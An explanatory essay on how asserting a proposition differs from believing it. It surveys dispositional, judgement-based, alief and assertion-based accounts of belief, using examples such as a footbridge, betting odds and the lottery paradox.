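# The gap between asserting a proposition and believing it

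## What asserting, believing and being committed mean

To assert something is to claim that it is the case, and to believe something is to take it to be the case. People usually say what they think and act on it. But a person can assert something without reasoning or choosing as though it were true, and everyone relies on many things they have never said aloud. Philosophers disagree about what belief is, and so about what people believe in these cases. This disagreement matters to pollsters and anyone else who has to ask people what they believe, because an answer is an assertion and may be a poor guide to what else the person thinks and does.

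Suppose Ruth and a friend come to an old footbridge over a river, and Ruth says, "The bridge is safe."

### Propositions and assertions

Ruth has said that the bridge is safe. What she said is a proposition, which is something that can be true or false and that someone else could put in other words. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) gives the example of "Snow is white" and "Schnee ist weiss", which express the same proposition. Ruth's friend could ask whether the bridge is safe, or doubt it, or deny it, and the proposition would stay the same. The American philosopher C. S. Peirce, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Assertion*, insisted on this difference "between a proposition and what one does with it".

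To assert a proposition is to say that it is true, in one's own voice, to an audience. Someone can say the words "the bridge is safe" without asserting that it is. The sentence "If the bridge is safe, we'll be home by six" leaves open whether the bridge is safe. An actor who says "The bridge is safe" on stage speaks as a character, and the audience doesn't take the line as a sign of what the actor believes.

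The definition does not require Ruth to believe what she asserts, so a lie counts as an assertion. A sincere speaker says only what she takes herself to believe, but people can be wrong about their own minds, so she may sometimes sincerely say something she does not believe.

Still, asserting is tied to believing by more than habit or good manners. Suppose Ruth says, "The bridge is safe, but I don't believe that it is." Both halves could be true, since the bridge's safety doesn't depend on her opinion, but the sentence sounds self-defeating. Philosophers call this Moore's paradox. G. E. Moore explained it by proposing that a speaker in some sense implies that she believes what she asserts. But she doesn't assert that she believes it, so Ruth's claim that the bridge is safe is true if the bridge is safe, whether or not she believes it.

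### Belief, credence and what else one could check

*Belief* (Mandelbaum and Ballarini 2025) defines belief as the attitude people have when they regard something as true. Nearly everyone in the debate could accept this definition, because it leaves open what "regarding as true" consists in. The everyday phrase "I believe" is less helpful because, as Mandelbaum and Ballarini point out, in English and many other languages it can signal either faith-like conviction or uncertainty. Philosophers also use "belief" for mundane cases, such as believing that there is a mug on the desk, and a person keeps such beliefs while thinking about something else. There are several ways of not believing something. Ruth's friend might think the bridge is unsafe, suspend judgement, or never have formed any attitude about whether it is safe.

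Beliefs also vary in strength. A credence is a degree of confidence in a proposition, on a scale from 0 (certain that it is false) to 1 (certain that it is true). The usual way to measure it is with a bet. Suppose a ticket pays $1 if the bridge is safe and nothing if it is not. If Ruth thinks the bridge is three times as likely to be safe as unsafe, her credence *c* satisfies *c* = 3(1 − *c*), so *c* = 0.75. The ticket's expected value to her is 0.75 × $1, so the most she should be willing to pay for it is 75 cents.

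Lottery cases suggest that believing something takes more than having a high credence in it. Someone holding a single ticket may have a credence of 0.9999 that it will lose and still regard the matter as open, while believing outright, with a lower credence, that her son is at school. Not everyone shares that intuition, and philosophers dispute whether belief and credence are two attitudes or one.

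So far Ruth's friend has only Ruth's words to go on. There is a good deal more that she could find out:

- whether Ruth walks across;
- what Ruth would bet on the bridge's being safe;
- what Ruth infers from its safety, for instance that they need not take the long way round;
- whether a collapse would surprise her, or only upset her.

The twentieth-century Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle described a similar mixture. For him, believing that the ice is thin includes telling oneself and others that it is thin, but also skating warily, shuddering, and dwelling on possible disasters (quoted in Schwitzgebel, *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, 2010).

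No single test settles whether someone believes a proposition, because what people do depends on what they want as well as on what they believe. A walker who thinks a bridge is rotten may run across it to escape a bull, and one who thinks it is sound may stay off because she has no reason to cross. Bets have a similar weakness. Kant, in the *Doctrine of Method* of his *Critique of Pure Reason*, called betting the usual touchstone of whether someone firmly believes what he asserts. His example is a man who talks as if he could not be mistaken, but who will stake one ducat on his opinion and not ten, because at ten he first realises that he may be wrong. Merle (2025) explains in *Kant's wager?* that if firm belief brings willingness to bet, then refusing a bet shows that firm belief is missing, but taking one does not show that it is present. The reasoning is valid, but the premise is too strong,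 since some people with firm beliefs refuse to bet because they think gambling is wrong.

### Saying, relying and two kinds of commitment

To rely on a proposition is to act, plan and draw conclusions on the basis of it. A person may say something and rely on it, say it without relying on it, rely on it without saying it, or do neither.

| | Relies on the bridge's being safe | Does not rely on it |
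|---|---|---|
| **Says that it is safe** | Ruth tells her friend so and walks across | A tour guide tells his party so and takes the long way round himself |
| **Does not say so** | A commuter crosses every morning and has never mentioned it | A walker distrusts the bridge, keeps quiet and turns back |

The commuter's case is much more common than it looks, because most of what people rely on is too obvious to mention. The bottom right-hand corner includes people who disbelieve the proposition and people who have never considered it, but it can also include believers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a Muscovite in 1937 who thinks Stalin's purges are wrong and wants to keep that opinion private. It also describes an American homebody who believes that there is at least one church in Nice, which is of very little practical use to someone who stays at home. So we can't conclude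 that someone lacks a belief just because they have never stated it or acted on it.

Ruth and the guide are both committed to the sentence "The bridge is safe", but in different ways. Ruth has an epistemic commitment, which means that she takes the proposition to be true and infers, expects and chooses accordingly. The guide has a practical commitment, which is a policy of asserting a proposition, or going along with it, for the sake of what the policy achieves. His policy keeps the party calm and keeps him employed. One person can have both commitments at once, as when a guide is glad to find that his script is true.

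Authors use these words differently. Jones, in *Is Scientific Theory-Commitment Doxastic or Practical?* (2003), considers whether scientists believe the theories they favour. He distinguishes a "doxastic" commitment, which is to the truth of a theory or of some proposition about it, from a practical commitment, which is behaving in accordance with the theory without holding it true. That behaviour includes teaching the theory, calculating with it and basing further research on it, so someone with a practical commitment may seem to others to rely heavily on the theory. Kant's "pragmatic belief", by contrast, is a real but uncertain belief that someone acts on. His example is a physician who must do something for a patient in danger and judges from the symptoms that the illness is probably consumption.

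Jones also distinguishes his two commitments by what a person can admit about her own reasons. A lawyer who treats her client as innocent can say openly that this is part of her job and still keep her commitment. A lawyer who *believes* that her client is innocent cannot say the same of her belief. The more convinced she becomes that she holds it for the sake of the job, and not because of anything that bears on its truth, the weaker the belief gets. Other people may explain her belief that way, and they may even be right, but she cannot accept the explanation and keep the belief in full force. Jones imagines a scientist who announces that he believes a theory because he invented it and wants to be famous. Listeners would conclude that he was joking or admitting that he didn't believe it. Jones supports this partly by challenging readers to find a counterexample among their own beliefs. The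 challenge is fair, but it makes the test depend on what people can say about themselves, and some people are bad at describing their own reasons.

### Why words and reliance come apart

When someone says that a bridge is safe but does not rely on it, the obvious explanation is that they are lying. Liars act on what they believe but say something else. If Ruth thinks the planks are rotten, she will stay off the bridge whatever she tells her friend. Frankfurt (1988), in *On Bullshit*, observes that a lie misrepresents both the facts and the liar's own beliefs. Someone who lies about how much money is in his pocket gives his victim one false belief about the money and another about what the liar believes.

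Other speakers don't care whether what they say is true. Frankfurt retells a story about Fania Pascal, who was recovering from having her tonsils out and told Ludwig Wittgenstein that she felt like a dog that had been run over. Wittgenstein was disgusted and told her that she did not know what such a dog feels like. Pascal was not lying, since she did feel bad. Frankfurt thinks Wittgenstein was bothered because she had described her feeling without caring whether the description was accurate. Frankfurt's Fourth of July orator, who talks grandly about the divine guidance of the Founding Fathers, has a clearer motive. He wants his audience to think he is a patriot, and does not much care what they conclude about history. Speakers like these may have no contrary belief for a bet or a test to reveal.

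Ignorance of one's own mind is different because the speaker is sincere. Kant's man with the ducats thinks he is certain until someone raises the stake. Ruth might be like him. She says that the bridge is safe and means it, but when her friend suggests that Ruth's small daughter go first, Ruth discovers that she is not so sure.

Sometimes people say things because their role requires it. A lawyer has to treat her client as innocent and a guide has to read out the safety notice, but neither needs a settled opinion on the matter. Often no one is deceived, because the audience knows what the job involves.

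Habit can produce the opposite mismatch, in which what a person says is up to date but what he does is not. Schwitzgebel describes Ben, who reads an email saying that the bridge on his way to work will be closed for a month. Ben sees at once that he will need another route, but he drives to the closed bridge the next morning and again the morning after. He forgets to allow for the longer journey, and he talks his spouse into fetching the dry cleaning although his new route goes past the cleaner's. If asked whether the bridge was open, he would sincerely say that it was not. The philosopher Aaron Zimmerman argues of a similar case that it would be inappropriate to call such a person ignorant or to try to persuade him with arguments, which suggests that he does not have the false belief. Schwitzgebel grants most of this but replies that people could still fairly criticise Ben for stupidly thinking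 that the bridge was open, and could remind him of the evidence he was neglecting.

So knowing the cause does not always settle what the person believes. Schwitzgebel's other main example is Juliet, a white philosophy professor who has studied the evidence and argues with complete sincerity that all races are equally intelligent, yet is more surprised by an insightful comment from a black student than from a white one. She may know this about herself and be trying to change. Philosophers have variously concluded that a person like Juliet believes what she says, believes the opposite, shifts between the two, or believes both. Schwitzgebel thinks it would misdescribe her to say simply that she believes what she says or that she doesn't.

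### Five views

These verdicts rest on different ideas of what belief is and how it relates to words. Schwitzgebel's *The Pragmatic Metaphysics of Belief* takes a "pragmatic" approach, on which belief is what guides action, so a person fully believes something only if she acts and reacts as if it were true. The opposing view, which Marley-Payne's *Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief* calls intellectualism, identifies belief with sincere judgement. It implies that people whose conduct conflicts with their sincere words believe what they say. Other philosophers add a second state, acceptance, which is deciding to use a proposition as a premise for some purpose, whether or not one believes it. Those who see assertion as a public undertaking ask what a speaker becomes answerable for by saying something, and *Commitment and Obligation in Speech Act Theory* describes this as an obligation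 concerning the truth of what she says. Finally, some hold that profession, which is declaring a belief to show something about oneself such as loyalty or membership, expresses a different attitude from the ordinary belief people rely on in practical matters such as crossing a bridge.

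## The view that belief is what a person acts and reasons on

If belief is what guides action, a person can believe a proposition without ever asserting it. Schwitzgebel gives the example of a lecturer who hears that John has replaced Georgia as head of her department. From then on she takes her questions and forms to John, and she looks for him, not Georgia, in the head's office. Schwitzgebel finds it somewhat amazing that so many tendencies can change at once. On this view, her believing that John is the new head consists in tendencies like these, even if she never says so aloud.

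Philosophers call such tendencies dispositions. A person can have a disposition for years without showing it, because it concerns what they would do if the occasion arose. In a blog post, *dispositionalism vs representationalism* (2016), Schwitzgebel writes that believing your daughter is at school is nothing more or less than being disposed to behave, think and experience things in certain ways. For example, you are disposed to go to the school if you decide you want to meet her. Nobody could list all the dispositions that make up a belief. In *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, Schwitzgebel compares beliefs in this respect to character traits. We can start describing how a smart person is disposed to think and act, but it seems impossible to finish without circularity.

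This view is attractive mainly because it fits our reason for attributing beliefs to people, which is largely to explain and predict what they do. A belief that affected only speech would be little help with that. What a person says is still evidence, since someone who believes that John is the head tends to tell people so, but it is only part of the evidence.

### From Bain to Ramsey's map

The nineteenth-century Scottish philosopher Alexander Bain connected belief with being prepared to act. *The Pragmatic Metaphysics of Belief* places him at the start of a tradition that includes the American pragmatists Peirce, William James and John Dewey, all of whom made patterns of behaviour central to belief. Peirce thought pragmatism was little more than a consequence of Bain's definition of belief.

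The philosopher Frank Ramsey (1903–1930) described beliefs as maps by which we steer. Two walkers can use the same map, one to find the village pub and the other to avoid it. Ramsey's comparison therefore allows for people with the same beliefs to act differently when they want different things.

Ramsey also wanted to measure how strong a belief is, and in "Truth and Probability", written in 1926, he proposed that its strength is roughly the extent to which we are prepared to act on it. He imagined coming to a crossroads and taking the road he thought was probably right, then seeing someone across the fields whom he could ask. The surer he is of his road, the shorter the detour he will make to ask. Suppose that reaching the right place is worth 10 units more to him than reaching the wrong one, and that the longest detour he would make has an inconvenience of 3 units. If the stranger is sure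 to know the way, the detour is worth making only if the chance of being on the wrong road is at least 3 in 10. So his credence that he is on the right road is 0.7.

### Reading a credence off a bet

Bets work in the same way but are easier to put numbers on. Suppose a man says he is certain that a bridge dates from before 1900, but he will pay at most 60 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if he is right and nothing if he is wrong. By the same reasoning that made Ruth's ticket worth 75 cents to her, his credence is about 0.6, so he is betting like someone who thinks there is a 40% chance that he is wrong.

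This calculation assumes that the man wants the money and chooses whatever brings the best return on average. It also assumes that each extra cent is worth as much to him as the last, and that a dollar is worth the same to him whether the bridge turns out to be old or new. He must also trust his friend to pay, and neither enjoy nor dislike gambling for its own sake.

People who have very little money don't value every cent equally. If the man has only one dollar, losing 60 cents would probably hurt him more than winning 40 would please him. Suppose that the value of money to him goes up with the square root of the amount he has. Then he will pay no more than 60 cents for the ticket when his credence is about 0.67, and the bet will make him look less confident than he is. But this can't explain why a man who was certain would stop at 60 cents. He would expect to gain 39 cents from a ticket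 at 61 cents with no chance of losing, so he would buy it however little he valued each extra cent. Either he isn't certain or something else is putting him off, such as a dislike of gambling.

It is harder to infer belief from betting when the value of the prize depends on the proposition being bet on. Suppose two women will each pay at most 60 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if a footbridge is safe. A dollar is worth the same to the first woman whether or not the bridge is safe, so her credence that it is safe is 0.6. The second woman wants to spend her money at the good shops across the river, so a dollar is worth twice as much to her if the bridge is safe. Her credence is only about 0.43, which means she thinks the bridge is probably unsafe, even though she will pay as much for the ticket as the first woman.

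Ramsey's answer to this kind of problem was to infer what a person wants and what she believes together, from many choices. He started with a proposition that she doesn't care about for its own sake, such as that a coin will land heads. If she prefers a holiday to a bicycle, but doesn't mind which of them she gets for heads and which for tails, her credence in heads must be one half. Ramsey could then use gambles on the coin to measure how much she values other things on a numerical scale. If she is indifferent between something worth 6 on that scale and a gamble that gives her something worth 10 if the bridge is safe and something worth 0 if it isn't, her credence that it is safe is 0.6. This method doesn't assume that every cent is worth the same, but the experimenter still has to find prizes that she would value equally whether or not the bridge is safe.

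The method also works only if her choices are consistent. If she prefers *a* to *b*, *b* to *c*, and *c* to *a*, no scale of values will fit her choices. Olsson (2015), in *Barcan Marcus on Belief and Rationality*, quotes the philosopher Donald Davidson's account of an experiment in which people chose between every pair in a small set of options, over several sessions. The options were complicated enough that nobody could remember their earlier choices, and nobody received any winnings until the end. Some of the early choices were circular in this way, but after six sessions everyone was close to perfectly consistent. Davidson thought they had had consistent values all along and had got better at choosing by them. He couldn't find a formal theory to explain this, and he gave up experimental psychology. If he was right about their values, some credences calculated from the first session's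 choices would have been wrong.

In his 1929 note *Probability and Partial Belief*, Ramsey dropped the psychological reading of probability from his earlier essay. He now treated probabilities as a condition of consistency within the theory that people act to get the best expected results.

### Marcus on believing and assenting

The philosopher Ruth Barcan Marcus thought that other philosophers had tied belief too closely to language. Wilkinson (2013), in *The Status of Delusion in the Light of Marcus's Revisionary Proposals*, quotes her example of a man called Jean and his dog Fido, who are lost and thirsty in a desert. They see a mirage and hurry towards it. We would explain Jean's behaviour by saying that he wants a drink and believes there is something to drink over there, and Marcus saw no reason not to explain Fido's in the same way. We can't ask Fido whether he takes the thing he sees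 for water or just for something drinkable, so it is harder to say exactly what he believes, but that doesn't show that he has no belief.

Richard (2013), in *Marcus on Belief and Belief in the Impossible*, quotes Marcus's definition of belief, on which someone believes something if, given her desires, needs and circumstances, she is disposed to act as if it were so. Assenting to a sentence is only one kind of action, and Marcus thought that even sincere assent was often a poor guide to belief, because people deceive themselves. She had a correspondingly broad idea of rationality. A woman who says she loves her partner but treats her badly is irrational in Marcus's sense, though she may have made no logical mistake.

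Wilkinson applies this to people with Capgras delusion, who sincerely say that an identical-looking impostor has replaced someone close to them, such as their father. We would expect someone who believed this to be frantic about where the real father had gone. Delusions often don't lead to the expected actions and feelings, so Wilkinson concludes that some of these patients do not believe what they say. By the same test, others do believe it, since about 18% of cases lead to violence against the supposed impostor. The philosopher Lisa Bortolotti objects more generally that plenty of scientific and religious beliefs also fail to guide action fully, yet we still call them beliefs. This would not have worried Marcus much, because she was openly proposing to revise how we talk about belief and was prepared to find that people believe less than they think.

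Marcus revised the principle that people believe whatever they sincerely and competently assent to, in response to a puzzle of Saul Kripke's. Pierre, a Frenchman who has heard that London is lovely, says "Londres est jolie". He later moves to an ugly part of London, learns English from his neighbours, and says "London is not pretty", without realising that this is the same city. This principle implies that Pierre believes London is both pretty and not pretty, though he has made no logical mistake. Marcus replied that assent shows belief only when what the person assents to is possible. London can't be both pretty and not pretty, so on her view Pierre does not believe that it is.

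Olsson points out that this doesn't solve Pierre's problem, because he still believes each half separately and they can't both be true. Richard sees a difficulty in the definition itself. Pierre might save up for a trip to Londres to get away from London. This makes sense once we know that he is acquainted with the city in two different ways, and in that sense he is acting as if London were not London. So even if we know someone's desires and circumstances, we can't tell how she would act on a given belief until we know how she identifies the things it is about. Richard sees merit in explaining belief through dispositions, but he thinks it is a mistake to define belief as a set of them.

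### The trembling Stoic

Some people are disposed to act in some ways, but not in others, as if something were true. Schwitzgebel imagines Kaipeng, a man convinced by the Stoics that death is not bad. Kaipeng can give the arguments and accepts them whenever he goes through them. But he trembles on the battlefield, and not only because he expects pain. He is sorry when a good person dies, and not just for the people left behind. He also tries to put off his own death, and not purely out of duty.

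Schwitzgebel thinks Kaipeng is somewhere between believing that death is not bad and failing to believe it. He compares such cases to his computer, which is almost always stable but tends to crash after a print job. The answer to "Is it stable?" is yes if his son wants to play games on a plane, but no if a friend wants to print her dissertation. A careful general answer would describe when it crashes. Likewise, someone predicting which side Kaipeng will take in a debate can say that he believes death is not bad, but his commanding officer should not rely on it.

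If Kaipeng's belief comes and goes, so that he has it in his study and loses it in battle, it is unclear what he believes when he is mowing the lawn and not thinking about death. People can also have both reactions at once. Juliet, the professor who sincerely argues that all races are equally intelligent, might undervalue a black student's essay on that subject while agreeing with its conclusion. Schwitzgebel also sees no use in saying that such people believe both things, because we would still have to add in which respects they act on each, and then calling them believers in both would tell us nothing more.

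Schwitzgebel does not doubt that a man who trembles on a glass floor high above the street believes the floor will hold him, even if trembling counts against Kaipeng's belief. The man's fear affects only a few of his reactions, and it arguably excuses them. He would presumably expect other visitors to get across safely, and it would not occur to him to warn them. Much more about Kaipeng conflicts with what he says, including some of his judgements, such as that a friend's death is terrible.

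Weakness of will calls for similar treatment. Suppose a woman says that smoking is ruining her health and then lights another cigarette. If she dreads her next check-up and begs her son not to start, her craving is enough to explain the cigarette, and there is no reason to doubt that she believes what she says. But if she is planning a long and active old age and thinks her doctor is fussing, craving does not explain everything that conflicts with her words. Schwitzgebel suspects that some cases of weak will are in-between cases of belief, and he would look at how widely the person's behaviour departs from her words and whether her inferences do too.

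These replies rely on excuses, and there have to be limits on what counts as one. Someone who believes the ice is thin may fail to warn the other skaters because the sun is in his eyes, or because he would enjoy watching them fall in, and neither is evidence against his belief. But with enough excuses we could credit anybody with any belief. Schwitzgebel's rough rule is to reject an excuse if accepting it would make the generalisation useless, though he admits he hasn't worked out the principles behind this. So two people could agree about everything Kaipeng does and still disagree about what he believes.

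### A practical argument for a demanding idea of belief

In *The Pragmatic Metaphysics of Belief*, Schwitzgebel starts from this kind of disagreement. He thinks the facts about people like Kaipeng do not force us to use the word "belief" in any particular way, so we should ask which way would be best for us.

His main example is Daniel, a graduate student who insists that low-paid workers deserve at least as much respect as professors. He means it, and tips generously. But when he corners a busser at a diner to tell him that clearing tables is just as valuable as writing philosophy, both of them can tell that something is wrong. He defers to doctors and engineers without thinking about it. If he saw a labourer stretched out in an exit-row seat and an engineer squeezed into a middle seat, he might briefly feel that this was wrong.

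Schwitzgebel argues that "belief" is one of the most important words in philosophy, so it should refer to the most important thing it could reasonably stand for. He thinks this is how people generally act and react, and he would use "judgement" for what they sincerely endorse. His most persuasive reason is that using "belief" this way makes it harder for people to flatter themselves. If sincere endorsement were enough for belief, Daniel could find out whether he believed in equal respect just by asking himself, and he would get a flattering answer. On Schwitzgebel's view, he has to look at how he treats people.

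Schwitzgebel accepts, as a drawback of his view, that "kind of" would usually mislead someone who asks Daniel whether he believes that the working poor deserve equal respect, because they want to know where he stands. Daniel may also feel less need to change once he learns that he never fully believed in equality, since his behaviour will no longer seem to clash with his beliefs. Schwitzgebel doubts that many people would react like this, and adds that it would sometimes be a good thing if they did, as with a mother who insists that her underachieving son will soon be a top salesman but otherwise acts with sensible caution about his prospects.

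A more serious difficulty is that we could pay just as much attention to how people behave and still use "belief" for what they sincerely judge to be true. Schwitzgebel doesn't object to this in principle, but he guesses that philosophers would be quicker to take behaviour seriously if "belief" covered it. He may be right, but someone who rejects this guess about philosophers could still agree with him about everything Daniel thinks and does.

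### Belief as a starting point for reasoning

Another version of the view focuses on what people reason from rather than what they do. Brian Weatherson's book chapter, also titled *Belief* (2024), starts from the idea that to believe something is to be willing to take it as given when deliberating about what to do or think.

He illustrates this with two baseball fans, Sully and Mack, who can choose one of two free bets. The first pays $50 if the Boston Red Sox win the World Series this year. The second pays $60 if this year's winner is the team that won in 2004. The Red Sox won in 2004, and Sully takes this for granted. He reasons that the second bet pays more if they win again and that neither pays anything if they don't, so he takes the second. Mack wonders whether they won in 2005 instead. He decides that it was very probably 2004, and that the second bet is therefore very probably better,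 so he takes it too.

Anyone who saw only their choices would think that Sully and Mack were in the same state of mind. But Sully relied on the Red Sox having won in 2004, while Mack weighed the possibility that they hadn't. In his earlier work, Weatherson tried to calculate people's beliefs from the results of their deliberation, which he now considers a mistake. This method would often work if people were perfectly rational, but people who reason badly can reach conclusions far from the ones their starting points support.

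This would also explain the lottery cases. Someone with a single ticket can be almost sure that it will lose and still not take that as given, just as Mack doesn't take 2004 as given.

What people take as given depends on the question they are considering. Weatherson thinks that we switch beliefs much as we switch maps, using a street directory for driving and a different map for hiking. He therefore adds a second condition. Someone who believes a proposition will give the same answer to any question that currently interests her as she would if told to assume that the proposition is true. For example, someone who believes that the Battle of Agincourt was fought in 1415 will say that it was six full centuries ago, and will give the same answer for the same reasons if the question begins "If the battle was in 1415".

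This condition has a strange result when the stakes are high. Stella is extremely confident that steel is stronger than Styrofoam. Someone offers her a bet in which she wins a penny if she is right and dies if she is wrong, and she sensibly refuses. If she had simply assumed that steel is stronger, she would have taken the bet. So Weatherson has to say that while she is considering the bet, she doesn't believe that steel is stronger.

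Jacob Ross and Mark Schroeder, who came up with the example, think this is implausible, because a rational person doesn't lose a belief without new evidence. On their account, believing something involves a default tendency to treat it as true in reasoning. The danger overrides Stella's tendency, but she still has it, so she still believes that steel is stronger.

Weatherson grants that his own conclusion isn't intuitive, but he thinks Ross and Schroeder's is worse. If Stella believes that steel is stronger, and knows that if it is, the bet will win her a penny at no cost, she ought to conclude that she is about to get a penny for nothing, and she would like a penny. Ross and Schroeder would have to say either that she fails to draw this very simple conclusion, or that she draws it and rationally turns the penny down.

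This dispute matters for anyone who tries to find out what people believe by raising the stakes. If Weatherson is right, offering someone a bet can remove the belief it was meant to test. If Ross and Schroeder are right, the offer can stop her from acting on a belief she still has. Either way, Stella's refusal doesn't show that she lacked the belief before she was offered the bet. The same goes for Kant's man, who will stake one ducat on his opinion but not ten. He may have discovered that he was never certain, or he may have stopped being certain because the stake rose.

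## The view that belief is what a person sincerely judges to be true

Raising the stakes may change a belief as well as reveal it, so it might be better to ask someone to think the question over and say what she concludes. Intellectualists hold that what she sincerely concludes is what she believes. Marley-Payne, who rejects this view, thinks much of its appeal comes from the idea that beliefs are intelligent states, and that only states involved in language and conscious thought are sophisticated enough to qualify.

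Another argument starts from how people make up their minds. If a friend asks Ruth whether she believes that the footbridge is safe, she examines the planks, not her own mind. Philosophers call this transparency. Buleandra (2011) explains in *The Prescriptivity of Conscious Belief* that the question whether to believe something immediately becomes the question whether it is true. Once Ruth has settled that the bridge is safe, she seems to need nothing more in order to believe it. If she flinches halfway across, she need not take that as a reason to think the planks are weak.

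### Alief on a glass walkway

If Ruth's judgement settles what she believes, her flinch must come from something else. Gendler (2007) proposes in *Alief and Belief* that it comes from a separate mental state, which she calls alief.

Gendler's first example is the Grand Canyon Skywalk, a glass walkway that sticks out 70 feet from the canyon's rim. A *New York Times* reporter saw a woman there clutching the glass side with one hand and a security guard's arm with the other, not daring to move towards the transparent middle. Gendler thinks that the visitors who do walk to the middle believe wholeheartedly that it will hold, or they would never have stepped onto it. But they also have an alief, which she puts into words as "Not a safe place to be! Get off!!"

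An alief usually has three parts linked by association. For a person on the Skywalk, these are the appearance of a sheer drop, a feeling of fear and a readiness to step back. Something in her surroundings or thoughts sets off all three, sometimes without her noticing. The alief only prepares her to step back, so she may still walk on.

Gendler argues that forgetting and doubt do not explain such cases. She once travelled to a meeting without her wallet and had to borrow cash from a friend. While explaining to him that she didn't have her wallet, she was rooting through her bag for it to put the money away. She can't have forgotten that the wallet was at home, because she was talking about it, and she wasn't checking in case it was in her bag after all.

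Experiments by the psychologist Paul Rozin and his colleagues make these reactions even harder to explain by what people believe. People watched an experimenter pour sugar into two bottles, then chose for themselves which to label as sugar and which as sodium cyanide. They were reluctant to eat sugar from the bottle with the cyanide label. In a later study, the second label read "not sodium cyanide, not poison". People were still reluctant to drink Kool-Aid sweetened from that bottle, though somewhat less so. They knew the bottle contained sugar and neither label suggested otherwise, so the word "cyanide" was apparently enough to put them off.

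Aliefs can also survive high stakes. H. H. Price described a man who will step into a muddy street to avoid walking under a ladder, but who walks under it without a qualm if he is about to miss a train. Price called this a half-belief. Gendler contrasts it with crossing a glass bridge over a chasm to reach her child, who is in danger on the far side. She would cross, completely certain that she would get over safely, but she would still hesitate and shudder. Getting used to the bridge might cure her of this, but more evidence that it was safe would not, because she already has no doubts.

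One objection is that "alief" may just be a name for a thought, a feeling and an impulse that happen together. Gendler replies that our needing three terms to describe the state doesn't show that it is made of three other states. She suggests that such patterns may even come first, and that beliefs and desires develop out of them. The judgement view doesn't depend on whether she is right, since it requires only that the visitor's fear is not a belief.

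But the Skywalk doesn't help us choose between the judgement view and the action view. Visitors say the walkway is safe, would bet that it is, and reason and mostly act as if it is, so they believe it on both views. The views differ over people like Juliet, the professor who might undervalue a black student's essay. An alief could easily explain a flinch, but it is less clear that it could explain the mark she gives an essay, unless it first distorts how good the essay seems to her.

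### Kaplan's assertion view

The philosopher Mark Kaplan connects belief with assertion more directly. In *The Bayesian Challenge* (1996), he imagines a detective who says she is between 80% and 90% confident that a certain lawyer committed a crime. A colleague says he knows how confident she is, but asks whether she *believes* the lawyer did it. The question seems reasonable, so belief does not seem to be just another word for confidence.

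Suppose that the detective's only aim were to say what is true about whether the lawyer did it. She could assert that the lawyer did it, assert that the lawyer did not, or assert neither. On Kaplan's view, roughly, she believes that the lawyer did it if she would prefer to assert it in that situation.

Kaplan's view is about what people would say if the truth were all they cared about, and people hardly ever speak with only that aim. The detective might accuse the lawyer to please her boss, or keep quiet for fear of being sued. The Muscovite who hides his opinion of Stalin's purges still believes that they are wrong, since that is what he would say if he cared only about the truth. The tour guide who tells his party that the bridge is safe might say nothing if he cared only about the truth. So on Kaplan's view we can't tell what someone believes from what she says unless we know her aim in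 saying it. Bets raise the same difficulty.

Trying to say what is true must also involve more than avoiding mistakes, because the detective could avoid every mistake by never saying anything. She has to weigh the risk of being wrong against the value of giving an answer. Two detectives could therefore have the same evidence and the same credence of 0.85 that the lawyer did it, but only the less cautious one would believe it.

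### A thousand lottery tickets

Suppose a lottery has 1,000 tickets and exactly one will win. A woman who holds one ticket has a credence of 0.999 that it will lose. She will readily say that it is almost certain to lose, but before the draw she would probably hesitate to say flatly, "This ticket will lose." The same woman might tell a neighbour without hesitation that the corner shop shuts at six, although her credence in that is only 0.98.

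So a high credence doesn't guarantee that someone is willing to make a flat assertion. It is harder to say whether it guarantees belief. One simple theory is that people believe whatever they have a high enough credence in, say 0.99 or more. The woman would then believe of each ticket that it will lose. If she also believes what follows from all these beliefs together, she believes that no ticket will win, though she is certain that one will.

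The probability that the first *k* tickets all lose is 1 − *k*/1000, so it falls gradually, from 0.99 for ten tickets to 0.5 for five hundred and 0 for the whole thousand. Raising the threshold doesn't help, because the same problem arises in a bigger lottery. A threshold of 1 would avoid the problem, but people would then believe very little. As Buleandra explains, following Kaplan and others, someone with a credence of 1 in a proposition should be willing to stake everything she has on it for nothing in return.

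The philosopher Richard Foley suggests giving up the rule that people ought to believe everything that follows from their beliefs taken together. Kaplan objects that we often argue against people by showing that their beliefs together lead to an absurdity. Without the rule, they could reply that they believe each claim separately but not all of them at once. Foley answers that such arguments are strong when used against a few beliefs but weak when used against a great many.

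The arithmetic supports Foley. If several claims can't all be true, a person's doubts about them must add up to at least 1. Someone with a credence of 0.8 in each of three claims has doubts totaling only 0.6, so if she learns that the claims can't all be true, she has to become less confident in at least one of them. The lottery player's thousand doubts of 0.001 add up to exactly 1, so she doesn't have to change anything. This seems a good reply to Kaplan, but it doesn't explain why the player hesitates to say that her ticket will lose.

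Timothy Williamson and Keith DeRose explain it by proposing that to assert something flatly is to claim to know it. If the woman says "This ticket will lose", her friend may ask how she knows, and may suspect that she has heard something about the draw. The friend would be disappointed if she cited only the odds. But perhaps she does believe that her ticket will lose, and the lottery shows only that assertion takes more than belief. After all, "I think it'll lose" sounds natural. Buleandra disagrees, partly because it would be odd to buy a ticket one fully believed would lose. This isn't decisive, since some people buy tickets for fun.

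In Kaplan's test, the woman's only aim is to say what is true, so misleading the friend is not a concern. It still isn't obvious what she would prefer to say. If she says that her ticket will lose, she has a 999 in 1,000 chance of being right. But she has no better reason to say so of her own ticket than of any other, and if she said it of all of them, she would certainly say something false. Nagel (2018), in *The Psychological Dimension of the Lottery Paradox*, traces the puzzle to the flexible ways people represent and reason about the world. If Nagel is right, we shouldn't be surprised if our verdict shifts, since the woman may have all thousand possible results in mind while she looks at her ticket, but none of them when she agrees to work next Monday.

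Kaplan's view also allows people to believe things they think are probably false. Suppose a historian's book makes 100 independent claims, and she has a credence of 0.99 in each. Her credence that they are all true is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37. Kaplan thinks scientists have to assert whole theories, and so have to risk defending something false. If the historian would assert everything in her book for the sake of the truth, then on his view she believes all of it, although she would be foolish to bet on it at even odds. Some people will think this is a good reason to reject the view. If Kaplan is right, though, a bet can measure the historian's confidence without revealing what she believes.

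### Believing as a commitment to the truth

People who imagine something, or assume it for the sake of argument, also treat it as true in a way. But if a bridge turns out to be rotten, someone who believed it was safe has made a mistake, while someone who only assumed so for the sake of argument has not. Singh, in *Belief as Commitment to the Truth*, explains this difference by describing belief as a kind of commitment. On this account, to believe a proposition is to represent it as true and, in doing so, to hold that representation to the standard of being correct if and only if the proposition is true.

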